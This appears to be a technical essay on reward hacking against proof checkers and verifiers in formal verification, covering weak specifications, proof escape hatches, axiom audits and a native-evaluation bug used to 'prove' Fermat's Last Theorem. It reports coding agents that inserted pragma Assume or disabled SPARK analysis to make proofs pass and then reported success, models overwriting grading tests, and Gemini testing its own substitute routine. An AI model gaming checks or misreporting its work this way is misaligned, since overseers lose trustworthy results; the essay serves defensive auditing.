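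Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a real checker under optimization, but with search instead of training. They left the models unchanged and used Lean's verdict to decide which approaches to pursue. They then checked which axioms each accepted proof depended on. Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already known to have exploited a Lean bug, depended on a skipped step even though they had compiled and passed a text scan for skipped steps.

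| Attempts per problem | False passes, plain sampling | False passes, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More attempts came with more false passes, as expected from the selection argument. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search. Their caution seems right, because the counts are small and all come from one model.

### Whether a proof checker is different

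Unlike a kernel, most of the flawed checkers above were weak by design. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which argued that training on verifiable rewards practically eliminates this kind of gaming because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Even Arunkumar and colleagues begin by describing the verifiers used in mathematics and code as exact. This argument has merit, since people have got language-model judges to approve an answer consisting of a single colon, which no kernel would accept as a proof.

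The kernel determines exactly whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but the reward usually depends on more than that. Training rewards exploiting any flaw in the trusted base that can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

| Part of the trusted base | Can a flaw here earn a reward? |
|---|---|
| Specification | Yes, if the wrong code meets it |
| Axioms and escape hatches | Yes, unless the reward excludes them |
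| Parser and the program that reports the verdict | Yes |
| Kernel, or translator and solver | Yes |
| Compiler for the finished program | Only if the reward also depends on running the program |
| Hardware that will run it | Only if the reward also depends on running the program |

A compiler bug can still ruin the finished program, but a model rewarded only for the proof gains nothing by finding one. For that part of the trusted base, a trained author is about as dangerous as an honest one. Training adds the most danger at the specification, because no improvement to the kernel protects it. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are vacuously true and statements that can't be proved. In training, a model can earn a reward on an unprovable statement only through an exploit, so these statements can do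 more harm than lowering scores.

GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, predicted "a constant arms race" between models and checkers. Another participant, Jason Rute, doubted that there would always be more bugs to find. He thought people could reduce the exposed code to a small, heavily inspected core and recheck proofs with other programs, including some based on other logics. In terms of the first calculation, Rute expects *q* to become so small that even 100 million attempts would probably find no bug. That is plausible for a kernel. GasStationManager answered that anyone who wants guarantees about running code must also trust the compiler, but agreed that the kernel and standard axioms might be enough for mathematics for now. A proof about code also needs a specification, which is usually much newer and less inspected than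 the kernel.

### What a trainer can do

The trainer can attack the checker before the model does. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes a procedure for this:

1. Generate answers that are known to be wrong, each with a typical kind of mistake.
2. Run the training checker and a stricter one on every answer.
3. Log both verdicts.
4. Repair the training checker wherever it accepted something that the stricter one rejected.
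5. Repeat with new variations.

Ray planted bugs in simple checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands and short programs. The buggy checkers accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, and the strict ones accepted none of them. A search given only the pass-or-fail result for each answer found an exploit within four tries in every trial, both for arithmetic and for commands. Those rates reflect Ray's planted bugs and ready-made answers more than they reflect real checkers. But Ray also tested math-verify, a checker that people use, and it accepted 10 of 60 answers that broke his stricter rules.

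A stricter alternative to math-verify accepted none of those 60, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 test answers, compared with 10 for math-verify. Another program accepted no wrong answers because it couldn't parse any of the input. A trainer who looked only at the count of false passes would have rated it perfect, so the log should list parsing failures separately from real rejections.

Known-wrong answers are easy to produce for a proof checker, because any purported proof of a false theorem is wrong. GasStationManager suggested putting false theorems among the training problems as canaries, or including both a statement and its negation. If the model gets a false theorem accepted, the checker has a flaw. Rute pointed out that a model may not try to prove something obviously false, so the canaries have to look plausible. They also cannot detect a weak specification.

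During training, the reward can also require a stricter checker to accept the attempt. The stricter checker only has to run on attempts that have already passed, so if one in ten passes, it checks only a tenth of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a model that repairs software. Tests ran in a separate environment so that changes the model made to its own workspace could not affect grading. A language-model judge then examined each submission that had passed, and any it classified as a successful hack earned no reward. The developers also looked for near-identical submissions that had received different grades. In proof checking, a disagreement between two checkers deserves the same attention whichever one accepts. If only the training checker accepts, the attempt may be an exploit, and if only the stricter one accepts, training may be penalizing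 good proofs.

To save compute, Rute proposed using a fast checker inside the training loop and running more rigorous checks periodically and on final results. That would stop a lab from publishing false proofs, but the model would still have trained on the fast checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's summary of the arithmetic experiments suggests that occasional rigorous checks are a weak remedy. When a perfect checker supplied the reward at every tenth step, models that would have stalled eventually learned the task. Preventing the collapses required using it at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

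### The checker that stays out of training

At least one checker should have no influence on the reward, however strict the reward is. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness in the training record, nobody can tell from that record whether accepted answers are wrong, even with every attempt, verdict and gradient. Suppose two customers each ask for a sorting routine and submit only clause 1, "the output is in order". One needs nothing more, but the other forgot to say that she wants her own numbers back. Training produces the same attempts, verdicts and logs for both, so finding out that the routine is useless to the second customer requires information from outside the logs.

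*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an independent check can reveal errors that the training grader misses. One language model rewarded medical answers based on lists of criteria, while a separate panel of models, not used in training, judged the same answers. With a weak grader, about 39% of the newly credited criteria were wrong at first, and the share rose by some 25 percentage points during training, but someone who saw only that grader's scores would have seen them rise. With a stronger grader, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%. These graders are far less reliable than a proof checker, but the same comparison can be made with an independent checker for Lean, or with a person who reads a sample of the accepted code against what the customer wanted.

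The outside checks need not cover every accepted answer. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues labelled accepted answers as correct or incorrect and used the labels to push the model away from the wrong ones. Correctness on new prompts reached 97.2% when they labelled every accepted answer and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter. A quarter was enough partly because the wrong answers came from one kind of exploit, so the labelled ones were representative of the rest. Rare, unrelated exploits would be harder to correct from a sample.

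Using the labels in this way also makes them part of the reward. A held-out checker becomes less reliable in the same way if the trainer keeps choosing the model version that scores best on it, because the remaining versions will increasingly be ones that pass, whether or not they deserve to.

### What repeated patching leaves behind

After finding an exploit and repairing the checker, a trainer is safer restarting from a model saved before the exploit than continuing with the current one, because training may have made other exploits more common too. In the exponential-weights example, the first exploit became as common as honest proofs after 18 updates. A rarer exploit that starts at odds of one in a billion and also passes every time would take 23. If the trainer repairs only the first flaw at update 18 and continues with the same model, the rarer exploit catches up with honest proofs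 five updates later. Restarting from the original model would give the trainer 23 updates instead of five. Restarting is still safer in real training, although there the rarer exploit would gain nothing until an attempt hit it, which might take a long time.

Throwing away models that get caught has a similar effect. GasStationManager worried that this might leave models which had "evolved" to avoid the canaries, but did not know whether that was realistic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 160 of 200 trained models are honest, 30 use an obvious exploit and 10 use a subtle one. If the canaries catch 27 of the obvious exploiters and one of the subtle ones, that leaves 160 honest models, 3 obvious exploiters and 9 subtle ones. The test was worth running, because exploiters have dropped from 20% of the models to 7%. But three quarters of the remaining exploiters are subtle, up from one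 quarter, and running the same canaries again will remove few of them.

Experiments offer some support for this. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to harden language-model judges by training them on the short strings that had fooled them. False passes fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the runs no longer collapsed. A fresh search then found new strings that fooled the hardened judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Helff and colleagues found answers in which GPT-5 had disguised a list of names as a general rule, and they suspect that training had rewarded concealment. Their own checker cannot have rewarded it, because it accepts an undisguised list just as readily. If they are right, the reward came from GPT-5's original training, which they could not inspect.

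The habit can also persist without the checker that rewarded it. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to pad its explanations and gave it real access policies, some of them written in Cedar, which it had never seen. It still named nearly every feature. Padding happened to lower scores only slightly on those policies, so the model also got the highest overall score of any they compared.

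Exploits can pass from one model to another through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, only 1.2% of the teacher's examples contained an exploit. The researchers then trained six of the distilled models in an environment where they could overwrite the tests that graded them. Two of the six began to do so within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without distillation, two of eight models also learned to overwrite the tests, but their true performance only stalled. With so few models, the evidence that inherited exploits are more common is weaker than the evidence that they do more damage. Filtering the examples by true performance removed the inherited exploits, but this requires a better checker than the one used to train the teacher.

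## Fixing the specification before the author starts

Better checkers would have stopped many of the exploits described so far, but they can't supply a clause missing from the specification. Whoever will accept or reject the code therefore has to settle the specification before the author writes anything.

With only clause 1, the routine that always returns an empty list meets the specification, so even a perfect checker has to accept it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that code satisfies the formal specification without doing what the specification's writer intended. Repairing the checker stops programs that pass without meeting the specification, but not useless programs that do meet it. Those programs then become the main shortcut left for an author trained on the checker's verdict.

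It is easy to repair a specification and still leave a gap. Here are three wrong sorting programs and four attempts at the specification:

| Program | In order | In order, same length | In order, same values ignoring repeats | In order, same elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Returns as many zeros as the input has numbers | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
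| Sorts, then drops repeats | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Only the last specification rejects all three. Requiring both the same length and the same values would not be enough, because a program could still turn 5, 5, 7 into 5, 7, 7.

### Training on weak specifications

In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 618 Dafny programming problems. Each problem came with a description, a specification and an empty program body to fill in. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Attempts also earned 0 if they bypassed verification in certain ways or changed the specification's preconditions (what must be true of the input) or postconditions (what must be true of the output).

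The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. In the thesis's abstract, this appears as an increase in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures include the partial credit, so they are not shares of verified programs. An attempt that compiled without verifying earned only 0.1, so at least 53% of attempts at the peak must have verified.

Tan then read the logged answers to five of the held-out problems. In one, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area left on a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called it. The model had left both specifications intact and used no escape hatch, so the safeguards caught neither answer.

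The program that returns 0 is useless to someone who wants to use the code, but the farm program gives the right answer if the helper is right, however little work the model did. A leaked helper spoils a training exercise or a benchmark, but it needn't matter to a customer. Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from either kind of shortcut.

To get better tasks, Tan took all 2,334 Dafny problems from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write code and a proof from a formal specification. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each problem from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution the specification leaked, and how hard the problem was. Tan kept 1,149 problems, allowing a little leakage, and repeated the training.

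This time the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The filter also discarded easy problems, and the new problems came from a wider range of sources, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much gaming the filter removed. Tan also notes that GRPO, the training algorithm, learns little from problems where every attempt fails. A later run with a 30-billion-parameter model, which saw the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts, raised the share of held-out problems verified from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan concludes that the choice of problems is part of the reward.

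### Five ways a true theorem can mislead

Trivial postconditions are only one way to end up with a correct proof of the wrong thing.

| Failure | On the sorting routine | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition is too weak | Clause 2 is missing | Write wrong programs and confirm that the specification rejects them |
| Nothing satisfies the precondition | The input must be empty and also contain 5 | Find an input that satisfies it |
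| Someone has redefined a term | "In order" is now true of every list | Freeze the statement and its definitions in a challenge file |
| The proof is about an easier program | The author proved a simple sort correct, but the customer runs a fast one | Test the proved program against the original |
| The display hides the meaning | Two different definitions both appear on screen as "sorted" | Print the definitions in raw form |

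### Wrong programs that the specification must reject

The earlier table of sorting programs is a small example of mutation testing. A person or tool changes a working program and runs the verifier on the result, called a mutant. If the mutant still verifies but its output differs from the original's on some valid input, the specification is weak. Anyone can confirm the difference by running both programs on that input.

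Silva and colleagues automated the search across 3,910 Dafny methods from two benchmarks. One method should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also verifies, because the postcondition again requires only a non-negative result. The benchmark had labelled this specification strong, meaning that it allows exactly one output for each valid input.

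Before looking for mutants, the tool tries to prove that the specification is strong by generating a small program that calls the method twice on the same input. Dafny then has to prove from the specification alone that the two outputs are equal. Silva and colleagues certified 587 specifications as strong and 3,323 as weak. In files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications that a language model had written as "strong" were weak. Human annotators did much better, but 19 of the 185 specifications they had called strong were also weak.

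The simplest mutant, a program that only returns default values such as zero or an empty list, was also the most useful. It exposed 68.7% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample. Adding a mutant that swaps the first two elements of a list raised this to 77.0%, and a set of 12 kinds of change reached 93.7%. A recipient can write the first two mutants in a few minutes without special tools.

These benchmark problems are small, but experts also leave gaps in the specifications of large systems. Silva and colleagues describe earlier work on IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its code ensured that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Researchers disabled the safeguard with a small patch, and the system still verified. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) ran mutation tests on 794 real Dafny programs, manually examined some of the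 surviving mutants and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines.

A surviving mutant still needs closer inspection, because it may behave exactly like the original. Silva and colleagues' tool found no certificate for 340 methods, so it scored 324 of them by the share of mutants that fail to verify. It could not classify the other 16. Of the 72 strong specifications among the 324, 61 scored below 100% because of such equivalent mutants, while 21 weak specifications scored 100%. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, either. If it doesn't matter how ties are ordered when customers are sorted by age, the specification can leave that open.

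The choice of wrong programs should also depend on who is writing the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, and some of the mutations in *MutDafny* come from real bug fixes. These are sensible choices for an honest author, but one trained on the checker's verdict may settle on a program that no engineer would write. The wrong programs should therefore also include ones that just return a constant, an empty result or the unchanged input.

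### Preconditions that exclude too much

A specification covers only the inputs that satisfy its precondition. If no input does, the specification is vacuous and every program meets it. A precondition that requires a list to be empty and to contain 5 is obviously contradictory, but two conditions from different files can conflict without anyone noticing.

Silva and colleagues test for contradictory assumptions by adding the claim "false" at the end of a finished proof and running Dafny again. If Dafny proves the claim, the assumptions contradict one another. If it doesn't, they still might, because the solver may have missed the contradiction. Finding an input that satisfies the precondition shows that they don't. Random guessing produced a valid input for 87.8% of the methods, and a generator that took the preconditions into account produced one for 96.4%.

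Accepting one valid input doesn't show that a precondition is broad enough. For a sorting program, a precondition that allows only the empty list passes this test but excludes every list that needs sorting. The recipient should therefore also run the precondition on a sample of the inputs the program will receive in use, and investigate any it excludes.

### Definitions and the challenge file

The sorting specification uses the phrase "in order", which is defined in some file. An author who can edit that file can make every list count as "in order". The text of the theorem stays the same, and the kernel rightly accepts the proof. *Adversarial inputs*, a page about Lean's type checker, warns that an author may redefine something deep in the chain of definitions, where no referee will look. A minimal checker does not guard against this because the new definition is logically sound.

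It can also happen by accident. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a translation from Python to Lean. The proof that the translation preserves a program's meaning could assume that the program terminates, which would make the proof nearly useless.

A challenge file contains the statement to be proved and every definition it depends on. The recipient, or someone the recipient trusts, writes the file and freezes it before the author starts. The author can add code, proofs and supporting lemmas elsewhere, and a tool later compares the finished proof with the file to make sure that the theorem the checker accepts is the one the recipient chose.

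*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of 43 Lean projects, each spread over several files. An AI agent may write only in marked regions. The grader inserts the text from those regions into a fresh copy of the project, so edits anywhere else have no effect. Bursuc and colleagues also insert a model's work into a fixed template. They worried that text in two editable regions could combine to disable the specification between them, but they never saw a model try it.

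Freezing a specification also freezes its mistakes, so the author needs a way to report them without being able to change the specification. In *Vero*, an agent can submit a formal proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the project's reference code violates one. A human curator then decides what to do. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. But neither kind of proof covers a specification that is too easy to meet, and an agent rewarded for passing has no incentive to report one, so the recipient still has to look for weak specifications.

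### Proofs about a different program

The LessWrong post describes an early version of Google's Gemini being asked to write tests for a deliberately broken sorting routine. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly, tested its own version and reported that the tests passed. A model can make the same substitution when it translates existing software into a proof assistant's language. It may simplify the parts that are hard to prove, which often contain the bugs.

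The remedy is to run the original and the proved version on the same inputs, as Cedar's team does every night. One of the post's authors did this with colleagues for GossipSub, a messaging protocol, comparing Go software with its formal model. New code has no original to compare with, so the recipient can instead use tests with known answers, which the author should not see. For some of their Lean tasks, Bursuc and colleagues withhold tests from the model because it could easily write a program just to pass tests it knew.

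A simpler program can also be a legitimate answer. Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes avoided an algorithm that was hard to verify by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is a problem only if the recipient needs something the specifications leave out, such as speed, so the comparison should include both programs' running times.

### When the display hides the statement

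A reader sees a formal statement only as some program displays it. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asked how someone else's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could give you a reason to believe the theorem. He started from the premise that you need some personal experience of understanding. If your screen shows a different statement from the one in the proof, you have understood a statement other than the one that was proved.

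The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk later coined the term Pollack-consistency for a property of proof assistants. Kubota, in a mailing-list message, describes it as "a system being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". In a Pollack-inconsistent system, a formula can change its meaning, or stop making sense, when someone copies it from the screen and re-enters it. *Adversarial inputs* mentions the related trick of using look-alike letters to conceal a change to an important definition.

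Raw printing makes such tricks much easier to spot. The recipient turns off custom notation, prints every name in full with unusual characters shown as numeric codes, and follows each definition down to a library the author could not have altered. The output is ugly and can be long, but it covers only the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

A program can also read the printed statement back in and compare it with the original. This check misses errors that cancel out. For example, if the system prints "true" as "false" and reads "false" as "true", the comparison succeeds. A separately written printer would probably reveal the problem. According to *Adversarial inputs*, protecting readers from misleading statements is still an open issue for Lean, partly because users can define so much syntax.

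### When an AI drafts the specification too

An AI system can draft the specification, but the author of the code and proof should not have the final say over it. A model rewarded whenever its proof passes would benefit from leaving clauses out of the specification.

A model trained only to write specifications can go wrong in the same way. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that is always false. It explains that an empty specification that verifies could otherwise get a higher reward than a serious attempt that doesn't, and the model might learn to write empty specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) uses a judge to catch specifications that give an algorithm for finding the answer instead of the condition the answer must meet. If a specification defines "sorted" as whatever a particular insertion sort returns, a bug in that sort becomes part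 of the requirement.

It is safer to have the specification drafted by a system that hasn't seen the code or tests that will be checked against it. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, tried something close to this on programming tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. One agent wrote a Lean specification from the description and the existing codebase, without access to the tests. Another agent translated the tests into Lean. Lean then checked whether a program that followed the specification would have to fail one of the tests.

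With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the system wrongly cleared 8.1% of the contradictory tasks. The same model acting as a judge, with a majority vote over five opinions, wrongly cleared 39.8%. Part of the difference comes from the system's caution. It returned "inconclusive" on 34.9% of the tasks, while the judge never did.

Biyani and Dvijotham also audited 60 of the system's machine-checked certificates by hand. They found that 52 were faithful to the task and the other eight were valid proofs that misrepresented it. The same model wrote both formalizations, so both could also contain the same misreading of the task, and a person still has to compare the draft with what the customer wants.

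Better automation doesn't remove the need for that comparison. Silva and colleagues' tool can prove that a specification allows only one output, but that output might be wrong. Among the human-labelled specifications, they found one that completely determined the program's behaviour but didn't match the task description. *Intent Formalization* argues that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

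### What review costs

A recipient can sometimes keep the specification short enough to write by hand. A commenter on the LessWrong post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are his own and, he hopes, random. The specification for the sorting routine takes only two lines, but according to Tan, expert mathematicians took a month to translate a single theorem statement into Lean for the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Adding detail about compilers or hardware makes the guarantee more specific but gives the reviewer more to read.

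Benchmark builders divide the work of writing specifications between models and people. For projects that start in Python, Ye and colleagues have a model draft each specification in ordinary language. A curator reviews the draft, the model translates it into Lean, and the authors then review the formal version by hand. The benchmark has 2,705 specifications for 743 functions. Some errors still got through, and agents later exposed them by proving a specification impossible to meet.

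Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to compare each translated specification with its source, and people inspected a random sample. They also examined five successful solutions from each source in each language. About 9% of the specifications behind those solutions were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The benchmark keeps flawed specifications partly because repairing them is a useful task in itself, but someone who plans to run the code can't be as tolerant of them.

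Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so a specification that has led to an accepted proof is more likely to be weak than one that hasn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of specifications are weak, and that a model always succeeds on those but on only 30% of the others. About 15% of the accepted programs will have a weak specification. The recipient should therefore review the specification before the author starts and again once a proof passes, especially if the program is surprisingly short. In Tan's logs, many verified answers added only a few lines or a call to an existing helper.

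## Finding every place where a proof was skipped

Freezing the specification stops the author from changing what the proof must establish, but the author can still leave part of it unproved. In the sorting routine, an author could prove that the output is in order and write an assume statement for clause 2, which says that no elements go missing. The verifier would still report success. Every major verification tool has ways to skip a proof, so the recipient needs a full list of the claims accepted without one.

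### What the tools allow

The table lists the main ways to skip a proof in seven tools. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, and its solver-based verifier is GNATprove. ACL2 is a theorem prover long used in hardware verification.

| Tool | Escape hatch and effect | Legitimate use | What lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` takes a claim as given; `{:verify false}` turns off the proof of one item | Putting off a hard step | `dafny audit` |
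| Verus | `assume`; `external_body` accepts a function's specification without checking its body; `assume_specification` does this for a function defined elsewhere | Calling unverified code | The guide's page on assumptions names no command, so search for each one |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume` takes a claim as given; `pragma Annotate` justifies a failed check; `SPARK_Mode => Off` excludes code | Facts about the environment; false alarms; code such as network access | The file `gnatprove.out`, and the `--assumptions` switch |
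| Lean | `sorry` stands in for a missing proof; `axiom` declares a new one; `native_decide` trusts compiled code | Drafts; extra mathematical principles; long calculations | `#print axioms` |
| Rocq | `Admitted` accepts a statement without a finished proof; `Axiom` declares one | Drafts; extra mathematical principles | `Print Assumptions` |
| Isabelle | `sorry`; `axiomatization` declares axioms; an oracle accepts an outside tool's result | Drafts; new theories; fast external solvers | `thm_oracles`, which covers `sorry` and oracles but not declared axioms |
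| ACL2 | `skip-proofs`; `defaxiom`; trust tags, which unlock unsafe features | Drafts; extra principles; links to outside tools | Certification of a file, which fails unless the caller allows them |

Commands change between releases, so a recipient should check them against the manual for the installed version. This matters most for the last three rows, which are based on long-standing practice rather than the current manuals.

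Some skipped proofs are not marked in the code. According to the Dafny reference manual, Dafny by default verifies only the files named on the command line. If one of them includes another file, the included file can contain a false lemma and the run will still succeed, unless the recipient turns on the option to verify included files. In Verus, according to *assume_specification*, the assumed specification of a function may be in a different module, or even a different package, from the function.

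One skipped check can also hide others. *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, a guide from AdaCore, which develops SPARK, explains that GNATprove assumes at each point in a program that all earlier checks succeeded. If a program asserts the same false claim twice, the first assertion fails but the second counts as proved. An author who justifies the first with an annotation therefore doesn't have to prove either one.

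GNATprove's summary table can therefore make code look more fully proved than it is. In an example from AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, the table lists 2,025 checks, of which 19 are "justified" and none "unproved". The "justified" column counts only checks with a `pragma Annotate`. If an author uses `pragma Assume` instead, the check passes and is counted as proved. Excluded code generates no checks, so excluding a difficult routine removes its failures from the table. To find excluded code, the recipient has to read the list of analyzed units and subprograms further down the file and notice which are absent.

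### Coding agents that skipped proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on about 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK. Coding agents running first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly all of it, while a human supervisor gave direction and reviewed the results. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations. During the first attempt at ML-KEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it added `pragma Assume` statements to make them pass and reported success.

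Human review caught this, and the agent's instruction file now forbids it. The agent stopped using that pragma to silence failures, but then marked code as `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places, so GNATprove no longer analyzed that code. The project needs this setting for code such as network connections, so Philipp can't ban it completely and relies on the written instructions and human review, with no automatic check.

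AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a similar experience. Tony Aiello, a product manager at AdaCore, asked an agent to translate part of a drone-coordination system from C++ into SPARK and prove that it had no run-time errors. The translation worked, but the agent could prove almost nothing and "littered" the code with annotations justifying the failed checks. Aiello then worked with the agent on and off for a couple of weeks to get much of the code through the prover. Some checks could not pass because the original C++ was wrong. For example, it could give a sensor's footprint on the ground a negative width, and the agent had copied that mistake. Anyone who accepted the annotations would have accepted bugs like this one.

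Both accounts show that current agents skip proofs when real ones are hard. Neither gives a count of skipped proofs, and neither project trained its agent on GNATprove's verdicts, so the accounts don't show how often this happens or whether rewards for passing the verifier taught agents to do it. Either way, recipients have reason to check every submission.

Benchmark designers had anticipated the problem. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the hints from 782 Dafny programs and asked language models to restore enough of them for the programs to verify. An answer counted only if it left the preconditions and postconditions unchanged and did not use `{:verify false}` or `assume false`. The prompts told the models to preserve the specification but didn't mention either of these constructs, so grading had to check for them. Philipp says that AlphaVerus, which generates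 verified Rust code, ran into the same failure as his agent and used an explicit filter against it.

A rule against `assume false` also has to cover other contradictory assumptions. Assuming that some number is both even and odd, for example, lets the solver prove just as much.

### Why a text search is not enough

A blog post also called *The Prover Is the Judge* recommends searching the source for "pragma Assume" after every edit and blocking the agent if the phrase appears. This would probably have caught the first evasion in the SPARK project, but it would have missed the excluded code. The search is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "pragma assume", which Ada treats as identical. And it would block legitimate assumptions.

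Adding phrases to the search helps only when a skipped proof leaves text to find. The release notes for adacovex, a small open-source tool for SPARK, describe a check that looks for an explicit instruction to turn SPARK off. The check passes even though GNATprove skips 196 units, because SPARK is off in them by default. The developers disclose this and say the units are out of scope by design. An author who wanted to avoid a proof could also leave a unit at the default setting, and the check would still pass.

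A dependency report is better because it starts from the theorem. Lean keeps the complete proof, so a program can collect every definition and lemma that the theorem and its proof mention, then everything that those mention, and so on. It stops at statements that have no proof, which are the axioms. Suppose the sorting proof has this structure:

```
sort_correct        uses   output_in_order  and  same_elements
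output_in_order     uses   insert_keeps_order      (proved)
same_elements       uses   insert_adds_one         (unfinished)
```

The report on `sort_correct` will include the axiom that marks an unfinished proof even if the author put `insert_adds_one` in another file, or used a macro to generate it so that the word "sorry" never appears in the source. The report leaves out any unfinished lemma in the library that `sort_correct` doesn't use, whereas a text search would raise a false alarm.

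Lean's editor is less informative. The Lean Language Reference warns that blue double check marks appear beside a theorem even when something it depends on is unfinished. In Vamshi and Yang's search experiment, too, some of the skipped steps showed up only in the axioms.

Solver-based verifiers usually keep no proof to trace, but they can still report some dependencies. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* presents a method for finding which parts of a Dafny program contributed to its verification. If a goal did not contribute, Dafny proved it vacuously. If an assumption did not contribute, the author can delete it, which leaves less for a reviewer to examine. GNATprove can warn about assumptions that are always false and code that can never run. AdaCore describes these warnings as a "smoke detector" for contradictions, but they are off by default because each one adds about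 a second of proving time.

### Reading a Lean axiom report

To get the report in Lean, the recipient writes `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. These are the entries that can appear:

| Entry | What it assumes | Decision on an AI-written proof |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal | Accept |
| `Quot.sound` | If a new type treats related values as the same, they are equal in that type | Accept |
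| `Classical.choice` | It is possible to pick an element from any type that has one | Accept |
| `sorryAx` | Whatever the missing proof should have shown | Reject |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | Compiled code agrees with the definitions it implements | Reject |
| A name containing `native_decide` | Compiled code got one particular calculation right | Reject unless the recipient has approved it |
| Anything else | Whatever its author wrote | Reject unless the recipient has approved it |

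The first three are Lean's standard axioms, and a proof may use all, some or none of them. A script can apply the decisions automatically, using either a list of forbidden axioms or a list of permitted ones:

```
forbidden list:   accept if no axiom in the report is on the list
permitted list:   accept if every axiom in the report is on the list
```

The two rules differ when an axiom is on neither list. The forbidden list accepts it, and nobody can list every such axiom in advance because authors name the axioms they declare. Even an ordinary Lean upgrade can introduce unlisted axioms. Through version 4.28, every use of native evaluation appeared in the report as `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, according to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's standard tactics for native evaluation create a separate axiom for each calculation. A recipient who had forbidden only `sorryAx` and `Lean.trustCompiler`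 would have started accepting native evaluation after the upgrade without any warning.

A permitted list would have rejected the new names until someone looked into them. It will sometimes reject a harmless proof, but that only takes up a reviewer's time, while a gap in a forbidden list can let a false theorem through. The list should record each axiom's statement as well as its name, because a name alone doesn't determine what the axiom assumes. The recipient also has to produce the report somewhere the author's code can't interfere with it, since a Lean file can run programs while it compiles.

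A list of permitted exclusions would also help the SPARK project, where the code for random numbers and network connections legitimately has SPARK turned off. A script could permit those packages by name and reject any other code missing from GNATprove's list of analyzed subprograms. That would have caught the agent's later exclusions without blocking the network code.

### Native evaluation and a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

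Some proofs consist mostly of calculation, such as checking a property in a million cases. Lean's kernel can do the calculation by applying definitions one step at a time, but this is slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the functions to machine code and runs them, and the kernel accepts the result as an axiom.

The trusted base then has to include Lean's compiler and any faster code that a library substitutes for a function's definition. The kernel uses the definition while the computer runs the replacement, so if the two ever give different answers, an author may be able to prove both.

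The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that its staff were trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6 when they found a mismatch in one of Lean's text-handling functions. On an extreme input, the function's definition gave one result and its compiled code gave another. They could prove the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second by native evaluation, and the contradiction let them prove anything. They chose Fermat's Last Theorem, shortly after Anthropic had announced a complete formalization of it in 13 million lines of Lean. Lean's editor put its usual check marks beside the very short "proof".

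The bug was outside the kernel, which had correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself five days after the report.

The axiom report for this theorem listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A recipient who checked the report against a list of permitted axioms would have rejected the proof without knowing about the bug, but one who had forbidden only the older `Lean.trustCompiler` would have accepted it.

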